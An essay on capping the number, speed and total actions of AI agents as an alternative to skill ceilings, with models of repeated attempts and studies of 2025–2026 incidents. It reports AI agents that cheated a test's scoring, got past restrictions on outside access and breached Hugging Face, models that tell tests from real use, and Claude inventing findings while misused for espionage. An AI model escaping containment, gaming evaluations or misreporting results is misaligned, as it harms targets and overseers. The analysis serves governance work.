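# Limits on the number and speed of AI agents as an alternative to ceilings on their skill

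## What would be limited, and how does that differ from a ceiling on skill?

Limits on the number and speed of AI agents cap how many copies of an agent run at once, how fast the copies act, or how many actions they take on other people's systems. A ceiling on skill instead lets an agent run only if tests place its skill below a set level, such as that of a human expert. People who favour limits on number and speed suspect that some catastrophic uses of agents need many cheap attempts more than they need expertise.

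An AI agent is an AI system that works towards a goal over many steps with little human oversight. For example, agents can create files, take actions on the web and delegate tasks to other agents (*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, 2026). Each agent is built around a model, the trained program that turns inputs into outputs. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe the rest of the agent as tools (memory, a web browser, a computer interface) and "scaffolding", the code that connects the tools to the model.

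The number of steps an agent will take is not fixed in advance. Under the definition in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026), a language model determines the actions, their order and their number while the agent runs. One of the paper's examples is a customer service agent that retrieves a support ticket, looks up the customer's account, drafts a reply, checks the draft against a policy and sends it. Only the last step is an *external action*, meaning a step that changes or queries a system outside the operator's own, such as an email, a login, an order or a web request. An agent may do a lot of work and take few external actions, or the reverse.

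### Copies and what they cost

An *agent instance* is one running copy of an agent, with its own task and working memory. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) ties an instance to a context window (the text that the model can take into account at one time) and the user who started it, so one chat session is roughly one instance. Asking the chatbot to regenerate an answer creates another. Instances can also start other instances. In one of the paper's examples, a user tells an instance to run a personalised influence campaign, and it creates a new instance for each person it targets, so thousands may be running although the user started only one.

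A developer trains an AI model once, adjusting billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, until it performs well. Every copy uses the same numbers, so a new copy has everything the first one learned, whereas a second human expert takes as many years to train as the first. The computation used to run a trained model is called *inference compute*, and the computation used to train it is called *training compute*. Both are usually measured in *FLOP*, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on a computer, and *FLOP/s* is the number of such operations per second. According to *Train Once, Deploy Many*, an essay from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, developers commonly train leading models on tens of thousands of specialised chips, while each running instance needs only a few dozen.

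The essay writes this as a production function. If *T* is training compute and *I* is inference compute, output is

f(T, I) = g(T) × I

so that, for a model that already exists, twice the inference compute runs twice as many copies and yields twice the output. Epoch AI assumes this proportionality; it has not measured it. It should hold well where there is plenty of separate work for the copies to do, and badly where they would all be doing the same thing.

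Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*, from October 2025, estimated how many human-equivalent workers the company's chips could support. The calculation starts from an estimate that GPT-5, then OpenAI's main model, produced about 19 trillion tokens (word fragments) a day. A person who thinks at 380 words a minute gets through about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, so that output would equal 80 million workers. But GPT-5 used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour, which lowers the number to between 2.4 million and 24 million. Combining the two methods gave a median of 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million.

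That range is very wide, and it covers only tasks that AI could already do, on the hardware of a year ago. Even so, its low end is 400,000 workers from one company. The same article put the cost of an hour-long debugging job at $1 to $10 for the model and $50 to $100 for a software engineer.

However, some of the recent gains in skill come from letting a model compute for longer on each request. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, a technical report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, points out that each copy then needs more compute, so fewer copies can run side by side. In *Keep the Future Human*, an essay against building AI that surpasses people, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) estimates that the original GPT-4 needed about 3 × 10^15 FLOP/s to keep up with human thought. For o3, a later OpenAI model that reasons at length, he estimates something like 10^20 FLOP/s to match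 human speed on a set of abstract puzzles. The hardware for one such copy of o3 would have run some 30,000 copies of GPT-4. These are rough numbers for old models, and the cost of a given level of performance has tended to fall, but they suggest that agents run by the thousand will often be much less capable than the best available.

### The argument about agents below expert skill

Aguirre wants strict liability, which holds developers responsible for harm without proof of fault, for AI that is highly autonomous, general and intelligent all at once. Developers of a system that lacks one of the three could claim a "safe harbor" and face ordinary liability instead. They could do so, for example, if the system is "weak", which he defines as roughly below human expert level at its intended tasks. He describes a personal assistant that is general, autonomous and trustworthy but limited in ability.

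He doesn't claim that such an assistant is harmless. His proposed tiers of regulation would require a safety case (a structured, evidence-based argument that the system is acceptably safe) and independent audits before anyone deployed an agent strong in both autonomy and generality. But he would set looser requirements for agents below expert skill than for those above it, and others go further and treat agents below that level as simply acceptable.

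The objection is that "below expert" is reassuring mainly because of what we know about people. A mediocre swindler does limited damage partly because he lacks skill, but also because he has to sleep, can hold only so many conversations in a day, and would have to recruit and pay accomplices to do more. A mediocre AI agent can run in thousands of copies, without rest, for the price of the computing, so low skill is the only one of these restraints that still applies to it.

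Aguirre's essay contains most of the premises of this objection. In a footnote about AI that competes with human professionals and experts, he lists its advantages: it does not tire, it runs faster on more computing power, and its owner can copy it along with whatever it has learned. None of these depends on the agent being an expert. He also counts more effective scams and spam among the risks that would remain if the world stopped short of superhuman AI. His scheme partly answers the objection. Alongside the liability rules, he proposes hard caps on computation, in FLOP and in FLOP/s, partly to keep AI from operating too quickly. But he aims these caps at superintelligence and sets them very high, so they would not constrain someone running a thousand copies of a modest model.

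The objection also has a weakness, because a thousand copies of an agent that cannot do a task at all still cannot do it. How much repetition adds depends on the task and on whether the failures are independent. Numbers plainly matter for bulk fraud, where one success in ten thousand is enough to make a profit, but they may matter little for some other harms.

### Three quantities and one identity

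A *volume limit* is any cap on instances, action rate or total external actions. Four symbols are enough to state the possibilities:

- *N*, the number of agent instances running at once;
- *r*, the *action rate*, the number of external actions per unit of time, taken here for a single instance;
- *t*, the running time;
- *A*, the total number of external actions that all the instances take in that time.

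They are related by

A = N × r × t

This holds by definition. If the number of instances or their pace changes during the run, *A* is the integral of N × r over time, where *r* is the average rate of the instances running at each moment. N × r is the action rate of the whole group, and a website the group is using would receive actions at that rate.

A *capability ceiling* is a rule that permits an agent only if tests show that its skill is below a set level, such as that of a human expert. Skill is not a term in the identity, so an operator whose agent passes the tests can still make *A* as large as it can afford, however low the ceiling is.

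Suppose an operator runs 1,000 agents, each taking 2 external actions a minute, for 8 hours. Eight hours are 480 minutes, so

A = 1,000 × 2 × 480 = 960,000

A person at a desk who takes one external action every five minutes, such as sending an email or submitting a form, takes 96 in an eight-hour day. In the same eight hours, 1,000 agents that each act once every thirty seconds, which is slow for software, take 960,000 actions, or 10,000 person-days' worth. The number of copies accounts for a factor of 1,000, and the faster pace for a factor of 10. If the agents run for 24 hours, they take 2,880,000 actions, or 30,000 person-days' worth.

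Because *A* is a product, an operator can still raise the other factors when one is capped. The table shows how an operator could reach the same 960,000 actions under different caps.

| Cap | What can still grow | A way to reach 960,000 actions |
|---|---|---|
| At most 100 instances | Rate and time | 100 instances at 20 actions a minute for 8 hours |
| At most one action per instance every 5 minutes | Instances and time | 10,000 instances for 8 hours |
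| Both of these | Time | 100 instances at the human pace for 800 hours, about 33 days |
| At most 96,000 actions a day in total | Days | Ten days |

A limit to human speed is less strict than it sounds. Each agent in the second row behaves just like the person at the desk, but the operator gets the same total in the same shift by starting ten times as many agents. Under a tighter rule, as in the last two rows, the operator can still reach the total, but it takes ten days or a month instead of one shift. That delay has some value if somebody is watching and can step in.

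All of these caps also need to apply to an owner's combined activity, because a person with ten accounts could take 960,000 actions a day under a cap of 96,000 per account. *Account splitting*, or spreading activity over many accounts so that each stays under its limit, in effect raises *N* without anyone counting the total.

The identity gives the same *A* for 960,000 web searches as for 960,000 bank transfers, so a sensible volume limit would probably differ by kind of action.

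### What each rule must observe

A capability ceiling requires somebody to test a model, usually before release, and infer from the results how it would perform on tasks that matter. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that results in controlled tests do not reliably show how systems perform in real use. They also report that models now more often distinguish a test from real deployment, so dangerous abilities could go undetected. Better scaffolding can also raise what an agent achieves after testing. The threshold itself is hard to define. Aguirre, whose scheme relies on expert level as a threshold, concedes that there is no single "human level", since people differ widely and a machine may be far ahead of them at one task and far behind at another.

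The same holds for ceilings on properties other than skill. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) proposes a maximum "agency level" and a ban on developing or deploying systems above it, by analogy with emission standards and thresholds for nuclear material. An agency level is a measured property of the system, so it is the same whether one copy is running or a million.

A volume limit requires counting what the agents do as they do it. Some counting is already routine. A *model provider* is a company that runs a model on its own or rented computers and sells access to it. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI while it runs, found that several large providers enforce numerical quotas, for purposes such as billing, preventing abuse and sharing out capacity. Anthropic's published limits range from 50 requests a minute on its first tier to 4,000 on its fourth.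 OpenAI limits requests and tokens per minute and per day for each organisation and model.

Together, the thousand agents in the example take 2,000 external actions a minute. If each action needed one request to the model, they would use half the request allowance of a single fourth-tier Anthropic account. They might reach the account's separate limit on input text first. That limit is up to 10 million tokens a minute, so 2,000 requests could average 5,000 tokens each, and an agent that rereads a long history at every step can exceed that. Anthropic therefore already counts requests and tokens, but it sets the limits for commercial reasons.

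Another problem is that the provider counts requests to its model, which are not the same as external actions. The customer service agent may call its model several times before it sends one email, and another agent might turn a single reply from its model into dozens of web requests. The *receiving service*, meaning the website, mail server, exchange or other system on which the agent acts, is best placed to count external actions. It receives each action, but it may not know which instance sent it, or whether two thousand visitors are run by one operator. Chan and colleagues propose giving every instance an identifier for this sort of reason, and *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) compares such identifiers to the process numbers that an operating system uses to monitor programs and restrict their resources.

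Anyone with the hardware can run an *open-weight model*, one whose parameters are published, without going through a provider. The only direct record of *N* is then on the operator's own machine, and everyone else has to infer *N* from the actions that reach them.

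## How far can numbers and speed make up for missing skill?

An agent with little skill at a task may still succeed once if it can try enough times. The number of tries it needs depends on its chance of success on each one and on whether its attempts tend to fail for the same reason.

### The chance of at least one success

Let *p* be the probability that a single attempt succeeds and *n* the number of attempts. A single attempt fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, so that the outcome of one has no bearing on the others, all *n* of them fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The probability of at least one success is therefore

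1 − (1 − p)^n

An agent that succeeds in 0.5% of its attempts on average has about a 10% chance of at least one success in 20 attempts, 63% in 200 and 95% in 600. An expert who succeeds 30% of the time is sixty times as likely to succeed on any one attempt, but 72 attempts give the agent the same chance as one attempt by the expert. An agent with a tenth of the success rate needs about ten times as many attempts for the same chance of success.

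The formula also implies that a handful of failed test runs cannot distinguish an agent with no chance of success from one with a small chance, a difference that matters greatly to an operator with a thousand copies. An evaluator who runs the 0.5% agent ten times will see ten failures about 95% of the time, and may well conclude that the agent cannot do the task. But someone who runs it 600 times has about a 95% chance of at least one success.

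All this applies where one success is enough, as when somebody wants to get into one particular network. In bulk fraud, every success adds to the harm. The expected number of successes is n × p, the number of attempts times the chance that each one succeeds, so it grows in proportion to *n* as long as there are fresh victims. A cap that halves the number of attempts therefore halves the expected number of victims, whatever the scale. Where one success is enough, cutting 2,000 attempts to 1,000 still leaves an agent that succeeds 0.5% of the time with a 99% chance of succeeding at least once.

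### Why copies fail together

Assuming that attempts are independent can overstate how much repetition helps. Suppose instead that the agent succeeds 5% of the time on one target in ten and never on the other nine. Its average success rate on a randomly chosen target is still 0.5%. But 200 attempts on one target now give only a 10% chance of success, because nine times in ten the agent has picked a target it can never beat. Twenty attempts give 6.4%, so the next 180 add less than four percentage points.

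An operator who does not care which target falls can do much better with the same 200 attempts by spreading them out:

| How the operator spends 200 attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 200 attempts on one target | 10% |
| 20 attempts on each of ten targets | 48% |
| One attempt on each of 200 targets | 63% |

Extra attempts help an attacker who will accept any victim far more than one who is after a particular bank or person. A cap of 200 attempts barely reduces the second attacker's chance of success, and even a cap of 20 leaves most of it.

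Copies of one model are likely to fail on the same tasks. They share the same parameters, so they have the same gaps in knowledge, and their operator usually gives them the same instructions and tools. They differ in the random choice of each token and in what they encounter as they work. That randomness helps when the model knows a good approach but seldom picks it, but not when no approach it would ever pick can work.

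Models that are invited to try again, with plenty of compute to do it, often produce the same answer. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) let models submit up to 999 answers to each problem, on budgets of millions of tokens. After each answer, a prompt invited the model to refine it or to try something substantially different. A second model stopped the run after three equivalent answers in a row. When the models weren't told whether they were right, between 92% and 100% of the runs on three sets of problems (in mathematics, medicine and software) ended this way, and the rest ran out of budget. The models could see their earlier answers within a run, so these results do not measure how alike separate copies are.

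When a task is a chain of steps, the chance of completing it in one attempt is the product of the chances at each step. If the agent has no chance at one step, p = 0 for the whole task and the formula gives zero for every *n*.

When a step is hard but possible, the number of tries an agent needs depends largely on whether it can keep its progress. A task with ten steps, each with a 50% chance of success, has a 1 in 1,024 chance of succeeding in one run. An agent that must start again after every failure needs about a thousand runs on average, whereas an agent that can retry the failed step needs about twenty tries at single steps. An intruder with a foothold in a network can often retry, but a scammer usually can't once the victim is suspicious.

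### A hundred copies of a small model

*Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct measurement of what extra copies add. It tested Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters, small by current standards, on 12 tasks. These included writing fast code for graphics chips, completing formal mathematical proofs, finding a source of groundwater pollution and exploiting a flaw in a web browser. Each agent worked for 12 hours, or six on the browser task. An automatic scorer graded the submissions, and only the best one counted. On two of the tasks, the agents saw no official score until the end.

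Wang and colleagues ran about 100 agents separately on each task and used the results to calculate how well the best agent in any smaller group would do. Twenty agents gave between 60% and 94% of the gain that about 100 gave, and fifty gave between 81% and 100%.

Their explanation is statistical. If the scores of single agents follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected best of *n* scores is

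μ + σ × a(n)

where a(n) is the expected highest of *n* draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It is 1.54 for ten draws, 1.87 for 20, 2.51 for 100 and 2.75 for 200. The first 20 agents therefore collect about three quarters of what 100 collect, which is inside the measured range. The bell curve also shows how steeply the price of missing skill rises. For a 63% chance of clearing a bar two standard deviations above its average, an agent needs about 44 attempts. If the bar is three standard deviations above, it needs about 740, and at four about 32,000.

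Extra attempts can help less than a bell curve would predict. On one of the chip-code tasks, the scores of agents working alone clustered just below a ceiling, and the best of 100 reached 11.8. More lone copies would probably have added almost nothing. But when ten copies worked as a team and shared their findings on a forum, the average team reached 13.1. The forum let agents avoid what others had already tried and build on what had worked, which made their failures somewhat less correlated.

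With a budget of 100 agents, ten separate teams of ten beat 100 lone agents on 10 of the 12 tasks and scored 27% higher on average. The largest difference was on the formal proofs, where the teams reached 54.8 points out of 100 and the lone agents 19.0. On the four tasks where the researchers tested a single team of 100, it scored worse than a single team of 64, and ten teams of ten beat it by between 8% and 30%. Those large sizes had only one or two runs each, and the decline may partly reflect the forum's design, because its index showed the biggest teams only their newest and unread posts.

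Wang and colleagues also compared the small model with OpenAI's far more capable GPT-5.6 Sol. A team of ten small agents cost about as much as one or two Sol agents. For the price of five Sol agents, the small model's teams beat Sol on 4 of the 8 tasks where the two could be compared. That count prices the small model by chip time, and pricing it by tokens raises the count to 6 of 8. The comparison slightly disadvantages Sol, because its copies all worked alone. Even so, many copies of a cheap model matched a much better one on about half the tasks, a kind of substitution that a ceiling on skill would miss.

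On the browser task, by contrast, which was the closest to a real attack, a hundred copies of a weak model did not come near the score of a stronger one. The task awards up to 16 points for successive milestones towards a working exploit. The best of 100 copies of the small model working alone scored 6 on average, and ten teams of ten scored 7. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a stronger model, scored 16 whether its copies worked alone or in teams.

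A high cap on instances would do very little to limit this kind of work. A cap of 100 would remove almost none of the gain, and an operator held to 20 would keep most of it. The cap would have to be well below 20 to reduce the gain much, and a cap of ten would still permit one team. Because separate teams don't depend on each other, ten teams of ten could work one after another under that cap and produce the same result in five days instead of 12 hours.

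Without a scorer to tell which of 100 attempts is best, picking one at random gives an average attempt, and making more attempts doesn't help. Wang and colleagues concede that choosing the best team would become its own problem in that case. Some harmful tasks are easy to score. For example, a stolen password either opens the account or doesn't. Others, such as writing a recipe for a weapon, may give no reliable signal until somebody does expensive laboratory work. When attempts can only be scored by trying them on the real target, every check is an external action that the receiving service can at least see.

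### One copy that works for longer

Under a cap on instances, an operator can also let one copy work for longer. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) calls this sequential scaling, in which the extra compute deepens a single line of reasoning. In parallel scaling, the extra compute produces many independent attempts, and somebody must choose among them.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has measured the effect in simulated cyberattacks. An attack on its test network, The Last Ones, takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full control of a company's systems, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete it. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of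 10 runs. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. The following month, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

The improvement from 3 successes in 10 runs to 6 in 10 on this network alone might be luck, because ten runs is a small sample. The true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65% in the first case and from 26% to 88% in the second. If the improvement is real, it came from a better version of the model, since the number of runs was the same.

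A model that succeeds on 30% of independent runs has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five. No realistic cap on instances would stop an operator who had such a model and wanted to compromise only one network. At the other extreme, McFadyen and colleagues found that the progress of Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model, levelled off on the same network, apparently at the limit of its ability, so more compute helped little. Limits on numbers matter most for agents between these two, whose chance of success on each run is small but above zero.

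An agent's place in that range can change quickly. AISI's second simulated attack, Cooling Tower, targets industrial control systems. The April version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the office-IT part of the network and could not complete the attack, but the May version completed it in 3 of 10 runs.

These runs each had a budget of 100 million tokens, and results depend heavily on the budget. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on the two networks. Performance rose with the logarithm of inference compute, so each tenfold increase in compute added about the same amount of progress, with no plateau. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues derive the same relation in theory. An operator therefore needs much more compute for each further step, and a limit has to cut compute severely to take many steps away.

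AISI also tested models on a set of shorter, self-contained hacking tasks. It found that models solved about 8% of these only when given 10 million tokens or more, in some cases 50 million. The six longest tasks would each take a human expert eight hours or more. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six every time with 2.5 million tokens per task, and without that limit it also solved the sixth every time.

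McFadyen and colleagues compared spending a fixed budget on one long run with splitting it across ten short ones, using five sets of problems outside cybersecurity. On expert exam questions, which the models answered without tools, ten short runs found a correct answer to 60.6% of the questions, compared with 41.7% for one long run. On longer tasks in mathematics and software, the advantage of ten runs was only about 3 to 6 percentage points, and it appeared only near the top of the budget range, because a run that is too short makes no progress. The benefit of splitting was also smaller for newer models, and three of the newest did better with one long run on the mathematics problems.

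By contrast, the small model of Wang and colleagues gained more from a second attempt than from a longer run on the one task where they checked. Its average score was 52.0 after six hours and 52.7 after twelve, while the better of two agents that each ran for six hours scored 57.6. Weak agents may soon run out of ideas and gain more from a fresh start, while strong ones make good use of the extra time. The evidence for a general rule is thin, since one study covered six models and the other checked a single task. But if the pattern holds, a cap on instances would constrain weak agents more than strong ones, and limiting the strong ones would require a cap on each user's total compute or running time.

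### Groups with no way to check the answer

Some operators will want many copies of an agent to reach a joint conclusion that nobody can check. *Flag Game* (Pavlova and Tanaka, 2026) describes a simple experiment on this, built partly in response to the July 2026 attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Each agent sees one small patch of a hidden national flag and guesses the country. The agents then exchange guesses, and sometimes reasons, in pairs. The score is the share of agents with the right answer at the end.

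Groups of agents using GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored highest with 16 agents and lower with more. In one run on the French flag, four agents together had too little evidence, 16 agreed on France, and 64 split between France and Peru.

The formula for repeated attempts is part of the explanation. If each agent has a probability *a* of seeing a patch that settles the question, the chance that none of *N* agents sees one is (1 − a)^N. Suppose that 10% of patches settle the question correctly and 2% point firmly to the wrong country. In a group of 16, the chance that at least one agent sees decisive evidence is 81%, and the chance that at least one sees misleading evidence is 28%. In a group of 64, these chances rise to 99.9% and 73%. Agents that saw a clear patch tend to stick to their view, so a large group usually contains agents committed to each answer, who keep the undecided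 agents divided. Pavlova and Tanaka's model reproduces the best score at a middling group size only if it also assumes that undecided agents lean towards one of the two answers when they hear it.

Large groups were also harder to correct. The researchers gave one agent in eight a patch that identified the flag clearly. This raised the score by 40 percentage points on average in a group of eight, but by only about 17 in a group of 128.

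The game's results don't show that 16 is a natural size for a cap. Pavlova and Tanaka warn against drawing conclusions about deployed groups of agents from their game, and the score is an average over the group. In the split group of 64, many agents did have the right answer. An operator with a scorer could keep that answer, and adding agents could then only help. In both the game and the team experiment, one large group of agents in constant contact was a poor use of many copies. A limit on the size of communicating groups would therefore do little to hold an operator back, since small separate teams tend to do better.

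### Speed

The formula for repeated attempts does not include time. If the target stays the same and nobody reacts, 600 attempts spread over a year are as likely to succeed as 600 in an hour. Speed matters when there is a deadline, for instance because a network's owner is about to repair a flaw, or because defenders have noticed the attempts and need time to respond.

Suppose that defenders need an hour from the first alarm to shut an intruder out, and that each attempt to break in has a 0.5% chance of success. A group of agents that makes ten attempts a minute can make 600 in that hour, which gives it a 95% chance of getting in. A group limited to one attempt every ten minutes can make only six, for a 3% chance. If the defenders take a month, though, the slow group makes more than 4,000 attempts and is practically certain to succeed. The value of a limit on the action rate therefore depends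 on how fast defenders respond.

Defenders who respond instantly reduce the value of numbers as well. Say that each failed attempt has a probability *d* of getting the agents locked out for good. The chance that they succeed before that happens, however many copies they have, is

p / (p + (1 − p) × d)

If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success and each failure has a 2% chance of being detected, an agent that keeps trying until it is caught has about a 20% chance of succeeding. An agent ten times as skilled, with a 5% chance per attempt, has a 72% chance. Against an alert defender, many clumsy attempts mostly raise the alarm, so skill matters more than numbers.

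AISI's completion rates do not show whether slower agents would help defenders in practice, because its simulated networks had no active defenders and the agents were not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI says it cannot tell whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system, and it is building test networks with monitoring and real-time response. For now, the case that slower agents would give defenders a useful chance rests more on arithmetic than on experiment.

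Speed also matters for work that has to happen in order. An intruder cannot search a server before getting into it, so extra copies can try different ways past the current step but cannot start on the next one. By Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, if a fifth of a job must happen in sequence, even a thousand copies can finish it at most five times as fast as one. For such jobs, capping the speed of each copy may do more than capping the number of copies, since an operator cannot make up for slower copies by running more of them.

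A speed limit on each instance is weak when the work can be divided among agents. On the groundwater task in the team experiment, each agent could submit an answer for scoring at most once every two minutes, or 30 times an hour, so a team of five could submit 150 times an hour. The agents organised themselves to use the extra submissions. In 86% of the teams on this task, agents announced what they would try next so that teammates would not try the same thing. In one team of five, a single agent listed the next answers to test and assigned each to a named teammate. But in the two runs where the researchers could match announcements to submissions, about a third of the announcements were for answers a teammate had already tried. A single team of ten also scored slightly below the best of ten lone agents on this task, 76.5 to 79.9. However, ten such teams beat 100 lone agents by 109.0 to 89.3.

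## Would limits have changed the incidents of 2025 and 2026?

Nobody can rerun a real incident with fewer or slower agents, but the records of four incidents from 2025 and 2026 are good enough to estimate at least some of the quantities in the identity and to ask whether a cap at a particular level would have reduced the harm. The standard of human speed here is the person at a desk in the earlier example, who takes 96 external actions in a working day.

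### The espionage campaign of September 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed hackers using its model Claude to break into other organisations. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a Chinese state-sponsored group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. A handful of the intrusions succeeded.

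Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from exploring a network to attacking it. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours trying to break into a target, and the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving. In another, Claude spent two to six hours taking data from a database, and the operator spent five to twenty minutes. At its peak, the group sent thousands of requests, several a second.

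This incident best fits the suspicion behind volume limits. The group relied overwhelmingly on ordinary open-source security tools, and Anthropic found that the group's custom software served mainly to connect those tools to the model. The model added a great deal of labour. If the shares of work reflect working time, the same staff doing Claude's share by hand could have handled only three to six targets instead of 30. Anthropic gives no exact number of successful intrusions, but if four succeeded, the same success rate across three to six targets would yield 0.4 to 0.8 successes on average and a 35% to 58% chance of at least one.

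Those figures are for removing the model altogether, and a cap would have done less. Existing quotas would hardly have mattered. Five requests a second is 300 a minute, less than a tenth of the 4,000 that Anthropic allows on its fourth tier. The first-tier limit of 50 a minute would have slowed the group at its peak, but a burst of 5,000 requests would still have gone through in an hour and forty minutes.

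A cap on instances also looks weak. If getting into each target took one to four hours, a group attacking its 30 targets one at a time, around the clock, would have needed 30 to 120 hours, or at most five days. This estimate is rough because Claude split the work among several sub-agents (instances that each handle one part of a job), and Anthropic doesn't say how many ran at once. The four-hour figure also leaves out some of the early exploration.

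Limiting the group's external actions across all its accounts to near human speed would probably have forced it to drop most of its targets. The exact limit needed can't be determined, because Anthropic published neither the number of instances nor the total number of requests. Even under such a limit, a government that badly wanted to get into one particular company could have used its whole allowance there.

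Slowing the group down might even have made its campaign quieter and let it run longer before anyone noticed. Anthropic says that the sustained nature of the attack eventually triggered detection, and the company then spent ten days mapping the operation and banning accounts.

One remaining human limit was that the operators had to check Claude's claims, because it often overstated what it had found and sometimes invented results, such as login details that did not work. This checking took up some of the time the model saved, and it would have grown with the number of targets.

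### The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026

Much better numbers exist for the breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face reconstructed what the agents did on its side, and METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' messages and records.

On 8 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents to take a test of hacking skill, intending to keep them isolated from one another and from the open internet. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by the end of 13 July. Many had tasks that were accidentally impossible, and they worked together on ways to cheat the test's scoring system. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, largely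 to learn how the scoring worked.

Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the attackers' actions, the first at 02:28 on 9 July and the last at 14:14 on 13 July. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's count. Over those 108 hours, the 700 agents together averaged about 160 actions an hour, or fewer than three a minute, and each agent averaged about 25 in total.

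The harm to the company was serious, but such access might have allowed far worse. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, agents ran code on 41 production servers, gained administrator control of at least one machine, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also accessed five customer datasets, all apparently connected with the test. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets on its site.

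A limit on the action rate would have had to be very low to matter here. At 50 actions a minute, the group could have taken all 17,600 actions in under six hours. Hugging Face could count only the actions it recovered, but even ten times as many would have averaged 27 a minute. The person at a desk would have needed 183 working days to take the 17,600 actions, so capping the whole group at human speed would have made the attack almost impossible to complete in a week. The same cap on each agent would have had no effect, since the average attacker took only 25 actions over several days.

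Response time mattered much more than the agents' speed. Agents first ran their own code on Hugging Face's servers on the afternoon of Saturday 11 July, and the company cut them off on Monday, about two days later. It has since changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. At 160 actions an hour, agents can take about 7,700 actions in two days and 80 in half an hour. To keep the total to 80 over two days, a speed limit would have had to hold the entire group to fewer than two actions an hour.

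The effect of limiting the number of agents is harder to judge. If OpenAI launched 20,000, the low end of "tens of thousands", 6% of them found the others and 3.5% joined the attack. At the same rates, 60 of 1,000 agents would have found the others and 35 would have joined. Of 100 agents, six would have found the others and three or four would have joined. The rates would probably have been lower in smaller groups, because agents that run alongside few others are less likely to notice any.

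It is unclear whether 35 agents would have been enough. Most of the 17,600 actions failed, which suggests that a larger group was needed. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, quotes the company as saying that agents bring "a step increase in the number of paths an attacker can test". METR also concluded that the group reached milestones that a lone agent of similar ability, even a long-running one, probably could not have reached. Some agents deliberately risked failing their own tasks to find something out for the others, which an agent working alone has no reason to do. However, those milestones concerned attempts to cheat the scoring, and the agents never found a general way to do so. METR warns that it is hard to tell how much coordination helped the agents and how much it distracted them.

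The attack depended on a few agents. One agent made the first useful discovery on the morning of 10 July and the next early on 11 July. Hundreds of others stopped what they were doing and joined only after a second agent had reproduced that second result. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack started, METR found that over 90% joined quickly.

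If the discoveries were mostly luck, the number of agents mattered a great deal. The chance that at least one agent would make the decisive discovery would have been 66% with 533 independent agents and only 10% with 53, if each had a 1 in 500 chance. But one agent made two discoveries in a row, which suggests that it was unusually persistent or well placed. If so, a much smaller group that happened to include it might have done as well. The experiments of Wang and colleagues, where 20 agents achieved most of the gain of 100, also suggest that a smaller group might have been enough. A cap of 1,000 instances might well have left the outcome unchanged, while a cap of 100 probably would have prevented it. The lower cap would also have made the test very slow, because 20,000 runs of a day each, 100 at a time, take 200 days.

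A limit on running time has better support, which comes from something close to a natural experiment. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents' runs ended at the same time, including those of every agent that METR had identified as a central coordinator of the attack. METR does not know why the runs ended. Attacks on Hugging Face fell sharply afterwards, although METR thinks a lack of useful results also contributed.

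The main attack began early on 11 July, more than two days after the first message on the evening of 8 July, so an overall 48-hour limit would have ended the test before the attack began. A 48-hour limit on each agent's run would have been less effective, because OpenAI launched more batches of agents on 10 and 11 July, and the new agents could read what earlier ones had left behind.

A limit on external actions would not have counted the 70,000 messages and files the agents exchanged, because they went through a server inside OpenAI. The attack did reach outside systems, but OpenAI had already restricted the agents' outside access to almost nothing, and the agents got past the restriction. A numerical cap enforced by the same controls might have failed too.

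### Nineteen actions in 122 test runs

Later that month, a similar incident happened on a far smaller scale at AISI, the UK institute whose simulated cyberattacks were mentioned earlier. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise that compared seven models on two simulated networks. The agents had open internet access so they could download tools, and the developers' misuse filters were off. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

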